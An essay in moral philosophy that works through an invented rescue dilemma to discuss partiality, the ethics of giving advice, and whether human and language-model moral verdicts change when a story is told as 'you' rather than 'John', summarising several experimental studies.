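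Hindering her raises the opposite problem. Suppose Mara does have oars and is rowing towards the first boat, and Ivo could hold her rope until the current took her to the second. Scheffler's hybrid view always permits the act with the best outcome, so it permits Ivo to hold on. Mara may also try to break free, because she is permitted to save her daughter, but that permission does not give her a right against interference. Many people would add such a right here because they think nobody should use force to keep a mother from her child, but it would need a justification other than the prerogative.

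Philosophers of self-defence disagree over a more violent version of this question. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by may help the victim of a murderous attack, since the attacker has no right to carry on. The hard cases involve people who threaten others through no fault of their own. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), a villain pushes a man off a cliff towards someone sunbathing on a deck below. If the falling man lands on the sunbather, he will survive and the sunbather will die. The sunbather can move an awning so that the man falls to his death on the road instead.

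One explanation of why the sunbather may do this is that people may give special weight to their own lives. Nancy Davis defended such a permission in 1984, as did Jonathan Quong in 2009. If this permission is the whole explanation, a passer-by with no ties to either person seems to have no reason to take sides, since one innocent person will die whatever happens. But the falling man's brother might have as good a reason to hold the awning still as the sunbather has to move it.

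Thomson thinks that a passer-by may move the awning on the sunbather's behalf, and concludes that the permission does not rest on special concern for oneself. On her account, the falling man, though not at fault, will violate the sunbather's right not to be killed unless someone stops him, and anybody may do so. Michael Otsuka objected in 1994 that a falling person violates rights no more than a falling stone does. The objection is strong, and without Thomson's claim about rights it is hard to see why a stranger should favour the sunbather over the falling man.

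No similar claim is true in Mara's case, because the strangers in the second boat do not threaten her daughter and would violate nobody's rights by being rescued. So even if Thomson is right about the awning, Ivo cannot use her argument to justify throwing Mara the line.

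## Whose reasons count when someone gives advice?

Mara has cast off but can still change course. She shouts to the shore, "What should I do?" Ivo has to decide what he is trying to recommend before he can answer. Using the numbers from earlier, each life counts as 1, and being the girl's mother adds 2 for Mara.

| What Ivo might ask himself | What the answer depends on | His answer |
|---|---|---|
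| What does Mara have most reason to do? | Her reasons, including her tie to her daughter | Go to the first boat, by 3 to 2 |
| What do I have most reason to say to her? | His own reasons for and against saying it | Not yet clear |
| Which outcome do I favour? | The value he gives each outcome | The strangers live, by 2 to 1 |

Two respondents could therefore agree about everything in the case but give different answers to "What should Ivo recommend?" because they understood the question differently.

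### Advice as an answer to the agent's question

People who cannot decide what to do often ask someone else the question they have been asking themselves. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, therefore treats advice as an attempt to answer the agent's own question, "What ought I to do?" On this view, Ivo has to weigh Mara's tie to her daughter because Mara would have to weigh it herself. If he told her which boat he would choose in her place, he would not be answering her question.

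Hambly (2022) argues in *Advice for Analytic Naturalists* that sincere advice must meet two conditions. The adviser must base it on something he takes to be a reason for the *advisee*, and he must not believe that the advisee ought not to do what he advises. An adviser who desperately wants a job can still sincerely advise a friend to apply for it, because his wanting it is no reason for the friend not to apply. But if a billionaire pays him to talk the friend into a terrible mistake, he is at best giving insincere advice.

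Hambly defends the second condition on the grounds that people ask for advice mainly to find out what they ought to do. If they only wanted to settle on something, they could toss a coin. Advice would be little use if advisers could sincerely recommend acts they believed to be wrong. This seems right, so Ivo cannot sincerely advise Mara to save the strangers while believing that she ought to save her daughter. He can "recommend" saving them only in the sense that he favours that outcome or has reason to say the words.

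Ivo has more freedom if he thinks Mara may go to either boat. The strangers' danger is a reason for her too, so he can sincerely advise her to go to them. If he is an act consequentialist and thinks she ought to save the larger number, he cannot sincerely advise anything else. Weighing her tie means giving it the weight he thinks it has for her, which might be none.

Another view is that advice should serve what the advisee wants. Stephen Finlay, whose account Hambly criticises, holds that to recommend something to someone is to draw attention to it with the apparent aim of motivating her to pursue ends she desires. Hambly replies with an example from Parfit, in which a medicine would give someone many more healthy, happy years, but taking it would serve none of her desires. It still seems possible to advise her to take it. Similarly, Ivo could advise a mother who felt nothing for her daughter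 to save the girl, if he thought that being her mother was itself a reason to do so.

Advice about *how* to do something is different. If Mara asks for the quickest way to the first boat, Ivo can tell her about the current even if he thinks she ought to go to the second. Hambly compares Ivo to a financial adviser who tells a client which cryptocurrency to buy while believing the client should buy none.

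### When the adviser has reasons of his own

Telling people what they ought to do is itself an act, and the adviser may have reason to avoid it. In 1957 the philosopher Brian Medlin used this point against egoism, the theory that all people ought to pursue their own interests. He thought that an egoist who preached egoism would be acting against it, because converts would pursue their own advantage at the preacher's expense (Hauptli 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*). John Hospers replied that an egoist can consistently hope that everyone *tries* to win, as a neutral spectator might at a game. According to teaching notes from Lander University, there is likewise no contradiction in telling both Jack and Jill, who are competing for one job, to do their best.

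Medlin's point shows that we can have good reason not to tell others what we believe they ought to do, but it doesn't refute egoism.

Suppose Ivo believes that Mara ought to save her daughter, but considers shouting "You ought to go to the second boat!" Let *q* be the chance that this would change her mind, and *d* the weight he gives to not misleading someone who has asked for his help. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values he gives to the girl's survival and the strangers' survival, he has more reason to be honest when

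$$d > q\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

A mother is unlikely to leave her child because a stranger tells her to, so let *q* be 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. If *d* is 0.2, Ivo should tell her to go to her daughter.

Suppose Mara calls to Pavel, whose son is one of the two strangers. If being the boy's father adds 2 for him, he values the strangers' survival at 4 and the girl's at 1. The right-hand side becomes 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and he has more reason to mislead Mara than to be honest. (Anyone who accepts a constraint against lying will object to weighing honesty in this way.) Yet what Mara has most reason to do hasn't changed, since Pavel's son isn't hers. Pavel could avoid the lie by shouting "My boy is in the second boat, please save him!" He would then be pleading rather than advising, telling Mara truthfully what he wants and why, and leaving her to decide.

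Professional duties can narrow or widen the gap between what an adviser believes and what she has reason to say. Imagine that all three people survive with injuries, and that the boat owner's insurance cannot pay everyone in full. Mara asks a lawyer, Ruth, whether to claim the full amount for her daughter. If Mara is Ruth's client, Ruth should advise her as the girl's mother and not steer her towards a smaller claim out of private sympathy for the strangers, though she may remind Mara that they are hurt too. If Ruth represents one of the strangers, she might believe that Mara ought to claim the full amount and still have a strong reason not to tell her. The decent thing is to explain whom she represents and suggest that Mara find another lawyer.

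Hana, a coastguard officer on the radio, must treat all callers alike. This rules out favouring her cousin, but it does not tell her how to answer Mara. Telling every parent to save their own child would treat callers alike, and so would telling every helmsman to go where the most people are in danger.

Hana does have another reason to send Mara to the second boat, because she is responsible for all three people in the water. But if she acted on that reason, she would be giving an instruction rather than advice. She could give it while believing that Mara, who is not on duty, ought to go to her daughter. If Mara radioed back, "But what do *you* think I ought to do, as her mother?", Hana would have to give her honest opinion or decline to give one.

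### When the adviser knows more

Advisers and agents can also reach different answers when nobody involved has any ties, because the adviser knows more. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case from Parfit, who credits it to Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The agent has enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If he blocks neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown.

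| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the agent thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves 5 miners on average, while blocking neither saves 9. He rightly concludes, "I ought to block neither shaft." Then an adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells him, "No, you ought to block shaft A," which also seems right.

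It is hard to explain how the agent and the adviser can both be right. If "ought" means "best given what the agent knows", the adviser's statement is false. If it means "best given all the facts", the agent's conclusion is false, and he could have worked this out, because blocking the correct shaft is certain to be better than blocking neither. If they use the word in different senses, the adviser's "No" doesn't contradict what the agent said. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare this to a person in Anchorage who hears someone in Miami say "It is warm here" and replies "No, it isn't".

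In another version, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will behave. Blocking A is certain to save nine, while each of the other options will save either all ten or none. The adviser should therefore say "Block shaft A", even though this isn't the best option given either the agent's information or all the facts.

Kolodny and MacFarlane favour a theory on which the agent and the adviser disagree about a single claim, whose truth depends on the information of whoever assesses it. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) discusses the same exchange between agent and adviser.

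Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, give a less radical explanation. They think an "ought" claim is incomplete until the context supplies a body of information and a standard. The agent and the adviser can therefore each speak truly relative to their own information. The adviser's "No" still makes sense because people often respond to the point of a remark rather than its literal content. When someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money", a listener can reply "Yes, that's true, she did". In the same way, the adviser is mainly rejecting the agent's plan.

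On this account, the agent's basic concern is to save the miners, not to find the correct answer to a question about "ought". Björnsson and Finlay imagine a physicist who arrives with information so complicated that the agent has a 0.01 chance of misunderstanding it and blocking neither shaft. Without her, he was certain to answer his question correctly. With her, his chance of doing so falls to 0.99, but the expected number of miners saved rises from 9 to

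$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9 = 9.99$$

She has helped him, which is a good reason to doubt that advice is only an attempt to answer the agent's question. People can even advise someone who has no question in mind, for instance by telling a father to take his daughter to the doctor about her cough. Kiesewetter allows for this by saying that advice addresses the question an agent would ask if he deliberated. Both accounts allow Mara's tie to her daughter to count. According to Björnsson and Finlay, advice has to promote the same values as the agent's deliberation, and Mara's deliberation is partly about her daughter.

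Kiesewetter defends a perspectivist account, on which what people ought to do depends on the evidence available to them. The relevant evidence is what they have when they *act*. By the time the agent moves the sandbags, the adviser will have told him where the miners are, so he ought to block shaft A. His earlier conclusion that he ought to block neither shaft was reasonable but false. If the adviser is out of earshot, or the agent has good reason to distrust him, the agent ought to block neither shaft. If his distrust is unreasonable, he still ought to block shaft A, because the evidence is available to him.

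This account awkwardly implies that an adviser who knows the miners are in A, but refuses to say so, could truly tell the agent, "You ought to block neither shaft." Kiesewetter replies that the statement would be true but misleading, since people normally assume that such advice rests on the best information the speaker could provide. The reply is plausible, but it implies that true advice can seriously wrong the person who receives it.

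Kiesewetter and the contextualists disagree about whether the agent's first conclusion was false, but they agree that a trusted adviser who knows where the miners are should tell him to block shaft A. Likewise, if Ivo can see that Mara's daughter has drifted onto a sandbank and is standing safely in shallow water, he should tell Mara to go to the second boat, however much weight he gives to her being the girl's mother. Once Mara knows about the sandbank, she should agree with him.

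If Ivo has told Mara everything he knows and her reasons still favour the first boat while his favour the second, more facts about the boats will not remove the difference. He should therefore use his own information when he advises her, but base the advice on her ties rather than his.

### AI systems as moral advisers

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) uses the term "artificial moral advisors" for AI systems that give people moral advice rather than act in their place. Suppose a user has $5,000 and could spend it on treatment for her brother or give it to a charity that would treat three strangers who are just as ill. She explains this to a chatbot and asks, "What should I do?"

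If the chatbot is there to advise her, it should take into account that the patient is *her* brother. It might still conclude that she should give the money to the charity, but it shouldn't do so because the patient isn't the chatbot's own brother. Giving weight to her relationship also doesn't mean taking her side. If her brother had injured a cyclist and she asked whether to lie to the police about it, the cyclist's claims would be among her reasons too.

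One objection is that a chatbot is more like Hana than Ivo, because it may advise millions of people, and a slight tendency to favour relatives could divert a great deal of help from strangers. But Hana is responsible for everyone in the water, and nobody has made the chatbot responsible for distributing its users' savings. It can treat users alike by giving each user's ties the same kind of consideration.

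The company behind a chatbot may have a stake in the answer, as Pavel does. It may want users to keep talking or to buy something, but that doesn't give them a reason to do so. A chatbot on an insurer's website is in much the same position as Ruth when she represents somebody else. If Mara asks it whether to claim in full, it should at least make clear that it works for the insurer.

A system that advises many people might also help them cooperate. In Parfit's example, two parents each have one dose of medicine and cannot communicate. If both consulted the same system, it could pass a promise from each to the other. They could then treat each other's children, which would be better for both children. Each parent would still be acting out of concern for her own child.

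A user's ties are different from her moral outlook. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared a model's judgements with a reference answer, while only 13 tested whether users or developers could steer a model towards a different moral profile. They object to relying on reference answers because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct verdict. This is a good reason not to insist that all advisers send Mara to the same boat. But she is the girl's mother, and an adviser with any moral outlook needs to notice that fact before deciding how much it matters.

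Users may not mention their relationship to the people they ask about. The best answer to "Should I lend Dan $2,000?" may depend on whether Dan is the user's son or a colleague, and a good adviser would ask. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether models could recognise that they needed more information.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability along with several others. In the first experiment, six models and a group of people responded to 12 short moral cases from earlier research, and 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. Four models did better than the human respondents at identifying further information that might matter, even though the researchers had picked the best human response to each case. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five skills tested.

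The second experiment used new cases with the morally relevant facts buried among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than humans at picking out those facts. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so the result may no longer hold. Still, the new cases are closer to how people ask for advice. A user might write four paragraphs about the loan and mention only in passing that Dan is her son.

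## Do people judge differently when "you" becomes "John"?

A woman deciding whether to lend money to her son would ask a chatbot what "I" should do. A psychologist studying the same decision might give volunteers a story about "you" or about "John". If the relationships and other facts are the same, the answer should presumably be the same. Two early papers reported that people's answers change a great deal with the wording, but most later studies have not found the effect.

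### Students and philosophers shift in opposite directions

People show an actor-observer difference when they judge their own behaviour differently from other people's. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, looked for one using a version of the trolley problem in which a bystander can throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Some students read that "you" were the bystander, and others read that John was. Far fewer students in the "you" group said that throwing the switch was morally permissible, so the students seemed to be stricter with themselves than with a stranger.

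Some philosophers defend their reliance on intuitions by claiming to be experts, so in *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked whether professional philosophers are immune to this effect. They gave the switch case to philosophers at a conference. They also gave philosophers and students Bernard Williams's case of a visitor who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and asked whether the visitor was morally *obligated* to shoot. The visitor was "you" in one version and Jim in the other.

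| Question | Respondents | Yes for "you" | Yes for John or Jim |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the bystander throw the switch? | 85 students | 65% | 90% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Must the visitor shoot? | 40 students | 19% | 53% |
| Must the visitor shoot? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |

The first row comes from Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment and the others from Tobia and colleagues. In both cases the philosophers were affected as strongly as the students, but in the opposite direction. All three differences that Tobia and colleagues found were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. But the groups were small. About 20 students read each version of the captives case, and seven people account for the whole difference.

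Each person read only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. We can still infer something about the flip rate, counted here over people instead of items. Let *u* be the share who would say yes only to the "you" version, and *j* the share who would say yes only to the John version. If the two groups were alike to begin with, then

$$\text{difference between groups} = j - u, \qquad \text{flip rate} = j + u$$

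In Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment the difference was 25 percentage points, so the flip rate would have been at least 25%.

### Larger studies find little or nothing

These results surprised the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had run similar pilot studies with Fiery Cushman and found almost no difference. In one of their stories, terrorists are holding a group of ecologists and eight children. One terrorist offers to help Nancy escape with the children if she kills a fellow hostage. If she refuses, everyone will die. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the thousands of respondents without graduate degrees gave an average answer of 4.3 whether the story was about Nancy or "you".

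Philosophers, with about 200 in each group, averaged 4.2 for Nancy and 3.9 for "you". They were slightly more lenient towards "you", as in Tobia and colleagues' study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several trolley cases also showed no strong or consistent difference.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman never published these pilots. Unlike Tobia and colleagues, they recruited people online, used a story in which the heroine would herself die if she refused, and asked for answers on a graded scale instead of a yes or no. If many people are nearly undecided, a slight change in opinion can greatly change the percentage who say yes, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

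The pronoun mattered more when it referred to the victim. When the hostage Nancy had to kill was "you", people without graduate degrees judged the killing less harshly, at 3.6 instead of 4.1, while philosophers' ratings hardly changed. Schwitzgebel treats this result as preliminary, and it did not appear in every kind of case. Even if the effect is real, it need not be a bias. A victim's consent may lift the prohibition on killing, and readers who would willingly die to save eight children can consent to their own deaths but not on a stranger's behalf.

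In 2018, a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy failed to reproduce Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result. Most of the project's other replications succeeded, so its methods probably don't explain the failure.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, then tested the effect in a large preregistered experiment, committing to its design and analysis in advance. Moral philosophers and laypeople read five scenarios, each designed to reveal a different bias. In one, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should make the noise when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed.

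The scenario that tested the actor-observer effect showed no significant difference in either group. Under a looser statistical standard, laypeople were biased in the other four scenarios but not in this one. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that this is "probably a non-effect in both groups". The same people did respond to other changes of wording, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the result.

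A change of pronoun might affect people's verdicts without affecting what they regard as a reason. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested judgments about reasons separately. In the first experiment, 199 people read about "you" or Abigail and rated whether certain facts counted for or against acting. When pushing a button would divert the trolley, 90% of those who read about Abigail and 84% of those who read about "you" agreed that saving five people counted in favour of pushing it. Neither this experiment nor a second one with 204 people found a significant effect of the pronoun.

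Andow's result is compatible with Nadelhoffer and Feltz's, because people can agree about the reasons in a case but weigh them differently. His result is also a little hard to interpret, because about a quarter of the first group did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counts against an act. Some of them may have been giving their overall verdict on the act rather than judging that one reason.

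Actually doing something may affect people's judgments more than reading about it with the word "you". In *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions*, Feltz, Harris and Perez had people play a game in which they could earn more money by imposing a penalty on someone else. The 15 players who imposed a penalty rated how intentional their own act was at 2.5 out of 7, but gave 3.7 to another player who had done the same to them. Resentment might explain the difference, since they were the other player's victims. In a second experiment, 95 people only imagined being a company chairman whose decision helps or harms the environment. In the harm case, their ratings of themselves and of another chairman did not differ reliably. Both experiments tested judgments about intention, not permissibility, but they give a reason to doubt that reading "you" makes people judge an act as if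 they had done it themselves.

Even if these experiments found no difference in the average answers, some people's verdicts could still depend on the pronoun. If 10% of people would say yes only for "you" and another 10% only for "John", the averages would be the same, even though 20% of people would change their answer. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask the same people about both versions, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers, and ask other people about one version twice to measure how often answers change when the wording doesn't. This is much easier with language models, which can answer each version without having seen the other.

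### Would a shift be a mistake?

Tobia and colleagues argue that whether a story is in the second or third person is almost always irrelevant to what is right. If moral judgements are universal, anyone who says that John may throw the switch must say the same of "you", whose position in the story is exactly the same. Very few people would defend a moral theory that permits an act only for "you", and "you" is a different person on each questionnaire. Agent-relative reasons do not justify a different judgement here, because they would need something like a tie between the agent and the workers, and neither John nor the reader has one.

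The obvious reply is that the experiments changed more than the pronoun. "Imagine that you are an innocent bystander" puts the reader in John's place, and readers know a lot about themselves but almost nothing about John. Philosophers might believe, for instance, that they would act from better motives than he would, or that they have a stronger duty to take on morally difficult tasks. The pronoun itself would then be irrelevant, but it would indicate a relevant difference between the reader and John.

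Tobia and colleagues answer that anyone who defends philosophers in this way has to show both that philosophers believe such things about themselves and that the beliefs are true. They cite some evidence that specialists in ethics behave no better than other people. Another problem with appealing to motives is that they seem to have little bearing on whether someone should throw the switch, though they may affect how much blame or praise he deserves. In an online discussion of his study, Wiegmann points out that if someone in a case like this asked what to do, it would be strange to reply that it depended on his intention.

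A survey of the research, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, suggests another relevant difference. People might know that sacrificing one person to save others would haunt them more than it would haunt most people. This could explain why fewer students thought that "you" must shoot the captive than thought that Jim must, since a heavy enough burden on the agent may remove an obligation. This explanation works less well for the switch, because expecting to be haunted might excuse someone from throwing it but does not make throwing it impermissible. It is also unclear why readers should assume that Jim would be untroubled afterwards.

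Feltz and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that people want to look good and so are reluctant to approve of a killing they would carry out themselves. This could explain the students' answers but would not justify them. It also doesn't explain why the philosophers showed the opposite pattern, unless philosophers think that being willing to make hard choices makes them look good.

The replications make both the accusation of bias and the excuses for it less important, because there is probably little or no average shift. They fit the view that most people treat the pronoun as irrelevant in cases like these. No survey can answer the moral question of whether people are right to do so, but the argument from similar positions is convincing as long as "you" brings no new ties, motives or abilities into the story.

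### What people would do for their own family

Studies involving relatives show a different gap, between what people judge right and what they say they would do. Kinship influenced the stated choice more than the judgment in both *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* and the experiment about sacrificing one brother for five that *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* recounts.

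Mara's case shows why these results are different from the actor-observer effect. The two may look alike because in both, a person's own involvement seems to change the answer.

| | Judgement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Third person** | Is it acceptable for Mara to save her daughter? | Would Mara save her daughter? |
| **Second person** | Is it acceptable for you to save your daughter? | Would you save your daughter? |

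Nadelhoffer and Feltz compared the two kinds of question in the first column. The moral question is the same in both, so a different answer needs a justification. The studies of relatives compared judgements with predictions, which can differ without contradiction. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, commenting on Horvath and Wiegmann's study, admits that in many situations he almost certainly wouldn't do what morality recommends. Such a gap between judgement and prediction may reflect weakness or partiality, but it isn't evidence that the moral judgement is biased.

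Often no failing is involved. If Mara may go to either boat, a respondent can judge both choices acceptable and still be certain which one she would make. The brothers' case may have a similar explanation. Killing one innocent person to save five could be equally wrong whoever the five are, even though love makes people much more likely to do it when the five are their brothers.

The two questions in the prediction column do not isolate the effect of the pronoun either. Readers answer "Would Mara save her daughter?" by guessing what a stranger would do, but they answer "Would you save your daughter?" by predicting their own behaviour. Two parents could agree about what is right and still answer the second question differently, because they know they would react differently.

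People's predictions about what they would do can also be wrong. In the same discussion, Wiegmann mentions research by Kathryn Francis in which people were more willing to sacrifice someone's life when virtual reality made the dilemma more lifelike. Someone who says he would never do it, and then does, was wrong about how he would act, but his judgement of whether it is right may not have changed.

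## Do language models judge differently when the perspective changes?

People's average moral verdicts seem to depend little on whether a story is about "you" or "John". Language models seem less consistent. In one large test, rewriting the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of their verdicts. But in most of the experiments, something else changed along with the perspective, and sometimes there was a good reason for a different answer.

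Four of the five studies below have come up already. The fifth, *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models do worse when a question about a dilemma is in the first person instead of the third.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | The main events of a quarrel | The narrator, the forum's wording, the tone, the question and the answer labels | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B |
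| Lee and colleagues | The dilemma, a described character and the correct answer | The grammatical person of the question | A benchmark of 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | The story and the rating scale | The party that the model imagines being | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick |
| *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* | The crime and the culprit | The question | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
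| Reblitz-Richardson | The facts and the options | The pronouns, the model's role and, in the main test, whether it could reason first | OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-OSS-20B |

The newest of these models date from 2025, and all of them are far behind today's best.

### Retelling a quarrel in another voice

In the Reddit study, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each conflict. Four other models then chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each verdict with the one that the same model gave most often in three readings of the original. The averages hide large differences between models:

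| Model | Verdicts changed by a point-of-view rewrite | Verdicts changed by a trivial edit | Conflicts on which three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.2% | 7.6% | 9.8% |

GPT-4.1 changed the fewest verdicts, but its changes are the hardest to attribute to chance because its flip rate is more than four times its noise floor, while DeepSeek's is only about twice its noise floor. Even trivial edits changed GPT-4.1's verdicts more often than its noise floor would explain, though this does not show in the average over the four models.

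The models' verdicts clearly changed with the rewrites, but the change in voice may not be the cause, because the labels changed too. The models judged the original stories with the forum's own labels, which apply a crude insult to one party, both or neither. For the rewrites, the labels used the words "at fault" instead. This is a different standard, because someone can think that both sides of a quarrel were partly at fault without thinking that both deserve the insult. The new labels could explain why the models blamed both parties more often after the rewrites, but not why they also blamed neither party more often.

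Changes to the instructions alone can have effects of a similar size. When the models had to give an explanation before their verdict on an unaltered story, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. These figures come from only 100 stories, which the researchers chose so that the four main verdicts were equally common. That probably raises the rates, because some verdicts are much less stable than others. Across all the rewrites in the study, 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with only 8.9% of verdicts against the other party. Even so, a researcher who changes the answer labels along with the narrator cannot attribute the whole effect to the narrator.

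A cleaner test of voice would compare the two rewrites with each other, since neither contains the forum's wording. If *f* is the share of verdicts on which the two rewrites differ, their flip rates of 21.3% (first person) and 27.3% (third person) imply only that

$$27.3\% - 21.3\% \;\le\; f \;\le\; 27.3\% + 21.3\%$$

If both rewrites changed nearly the same verdicts in the same way, *f* could be as low as 6.0%, below the average noise floor. If they changed entirely different verdicts, it could be as high as 48.6%. The headline figure of 24.3% could therefore reflect almost no effect of voice or a very large one.

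The audit of the rewrites is less reassuring than the paper's main text suggests. There, 94% is the share of the 100 audited rewrites that passed every check, but in the appendix it is how often the two reviewers agreed about whether a rewrite passed. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they disagreed about 25, so 26 rewrites were flagged by at least one reviewer and only one by both. The audit also covered every kind of rewrite in the study, including those that only added a sentence about the weather. If the sample was spread evenly across the kinds, only about 18 of the 100 rewrites changed the point of view.

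Retelling a dilemma in the third person can lose information. One narrator asks about a gaming chair that an ex gave them and told them to keep, but the excerpt from the third-person version calls the ex "their partner". A neutral retelling can also remove signs of the narrator's attitude, which can affect verdicts. When the researchers added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", 11.0% of verdicts changed, and the models blamed the narrator slightly more often. A model that responds to missing defiance or remorse is responding to information about a person, which may well be relevant to blame.

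Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that the models explained their verdicts more confidently after the third-person rewrite, and they warn that presentation affects the authority of a model's advice. Their confidence score adds one for each confident word, such as "clearly", and subtracts one for each hedge. It rose by 0.08 per 100 words, which is equivalent to one extra "clearly" in about 1,200 words. Users would be unlikely to notice this, because each explanation was only one paragraph long.

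### Asking the question in the first person

*CLASH* avoids the lack of an answer key by testing whether a model can apply a given person's values, rather than whether it knows what someone really ought to do. Its 345 dilemmas come from medicine, business, journalism and government. Each comes with 11 descriptions of someone called Character A, and the model has to work out whether A would find a certain action acceptable. In one dilemma, a psychiatrist is considering whether to train in giving hormone therapy to transgender patients. The correct answer is yes if A cares most about reducing gaps in healthcare, and no if A cares most about protecting the trust between therapist and patient.

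Lee and colleagues normally asked about A in the third person. When they put the question in the first person, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. To look for the reason, they measured how far a description could move a model from its own preferences. Suppose that 0 means always choosing safety over self-esteem and 1 means always choosing self-esteem. If a model's preference is *p*₀ without any character and *p*₁ after it reads about someone who puts safety first, then

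$$\text{steerability towards safety} = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0}$$

A model that moved from 0.4 to 0.1 would score 0.75. For most pairs of values, the descriptions moved the models further when the question was in the third person. The descriptions had more effect with first-person questions for some pairs, notably when the character put safety ahead of self-esteem. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models favour safety.

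We would expect this pattern if a first-person question encourages a model to answer for itself instead of for Character A. Where its preferences differed from the character's, it could then lose marks even if its own opinions were stable. The result is good evidence that models are worse at keeping to somebody else's viewpoint when the question is in the first person, but it does not measure how often their moral verdicts change with the perspective.

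### Imagining being one of the parties

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* tested models on 131 Reddit quarrels that had divided human judges, changing only whether the model judged as an outsider, as the narrator or as the narrator's opponent. The models rated each quarrel from 1 (blame firmly on the narrator) to 5 (blame firmly on the others). The average human rating was 3.

GPT-4o's average was 1.48 points higher as the narrator than as the opponent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar gap of 1.55 points, averaging 3.83 as the narrator and 2.28 as the opponent, compared with 2.71 in the third person. A rating can change by at most 4 points, so at least 37% of GPT-4o's ratings and 39% of Llama's must have differed between the two roles.

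The researchers did not report a noise floor for this comparison, but they did test the effect of reversing the order of the two answers. This moved GPT-4o's third-person average by only 0.13 points and Llama's by 0.34. Llama's shift when it played the opponent was 0.43, not much larger than its shift from answer order. The other shifts are too large for answer order to explain.

Agent-relative reasons depend on who acts, not on who judges, so they cannot justify these shifts. If a man was wrong to read his wife's messages, he was wrong whether he, his wife or a neighbour is asked to judge. In real life these people may know different things, but the model had the same story each time.

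It is less clear that the models' own judgments changed. "Imagine that you are the narrator" can be read as an instruction to play a part, and a model playing the narrator well will blame the opponent because the narrator would. Each model was also playing a persona with a particular age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality, which may have made the task seem more like role-play. To distinguish bias from acting, the researchers could have asked for the narrator's opinion and then for the model's own. If the model's own verdict had also shifted, that would have shown that playing the part had biased it.

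The result is still a warning for anyone who writes test items, because adding "You are the narrator" just to make a story vivid can also bring the narrator's grievances into the model's judgment.

### "Is it right?", "do people?" and "do you?"

The whistleblower study changed the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* combines three questions with four levels of severity, four degrees of closeness between the witness and the culprit, and 27 wordings of each combination:

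$$3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 27 = 1{,}296 \text{ prompts}$$

The crimes are assault, burglary and fraud. The fraud ranges from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000. The culprit may be anyone from a stranger to a close relative. For all three questions, the six models answered yes to reporting more often when the crime was serious and less often when the culprit was close to the witness.

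The models nearly always answered that reporting was right but predicted it in only about half of the prompts. For example, o3-mini was given a case in which a person's best friend breaks into a home and clears out the valuables. It answered that reporting this was right because friendship should not outweigh the duty to act. When asked whether people would report it, the model answered no, because loyalty may override the impulse.

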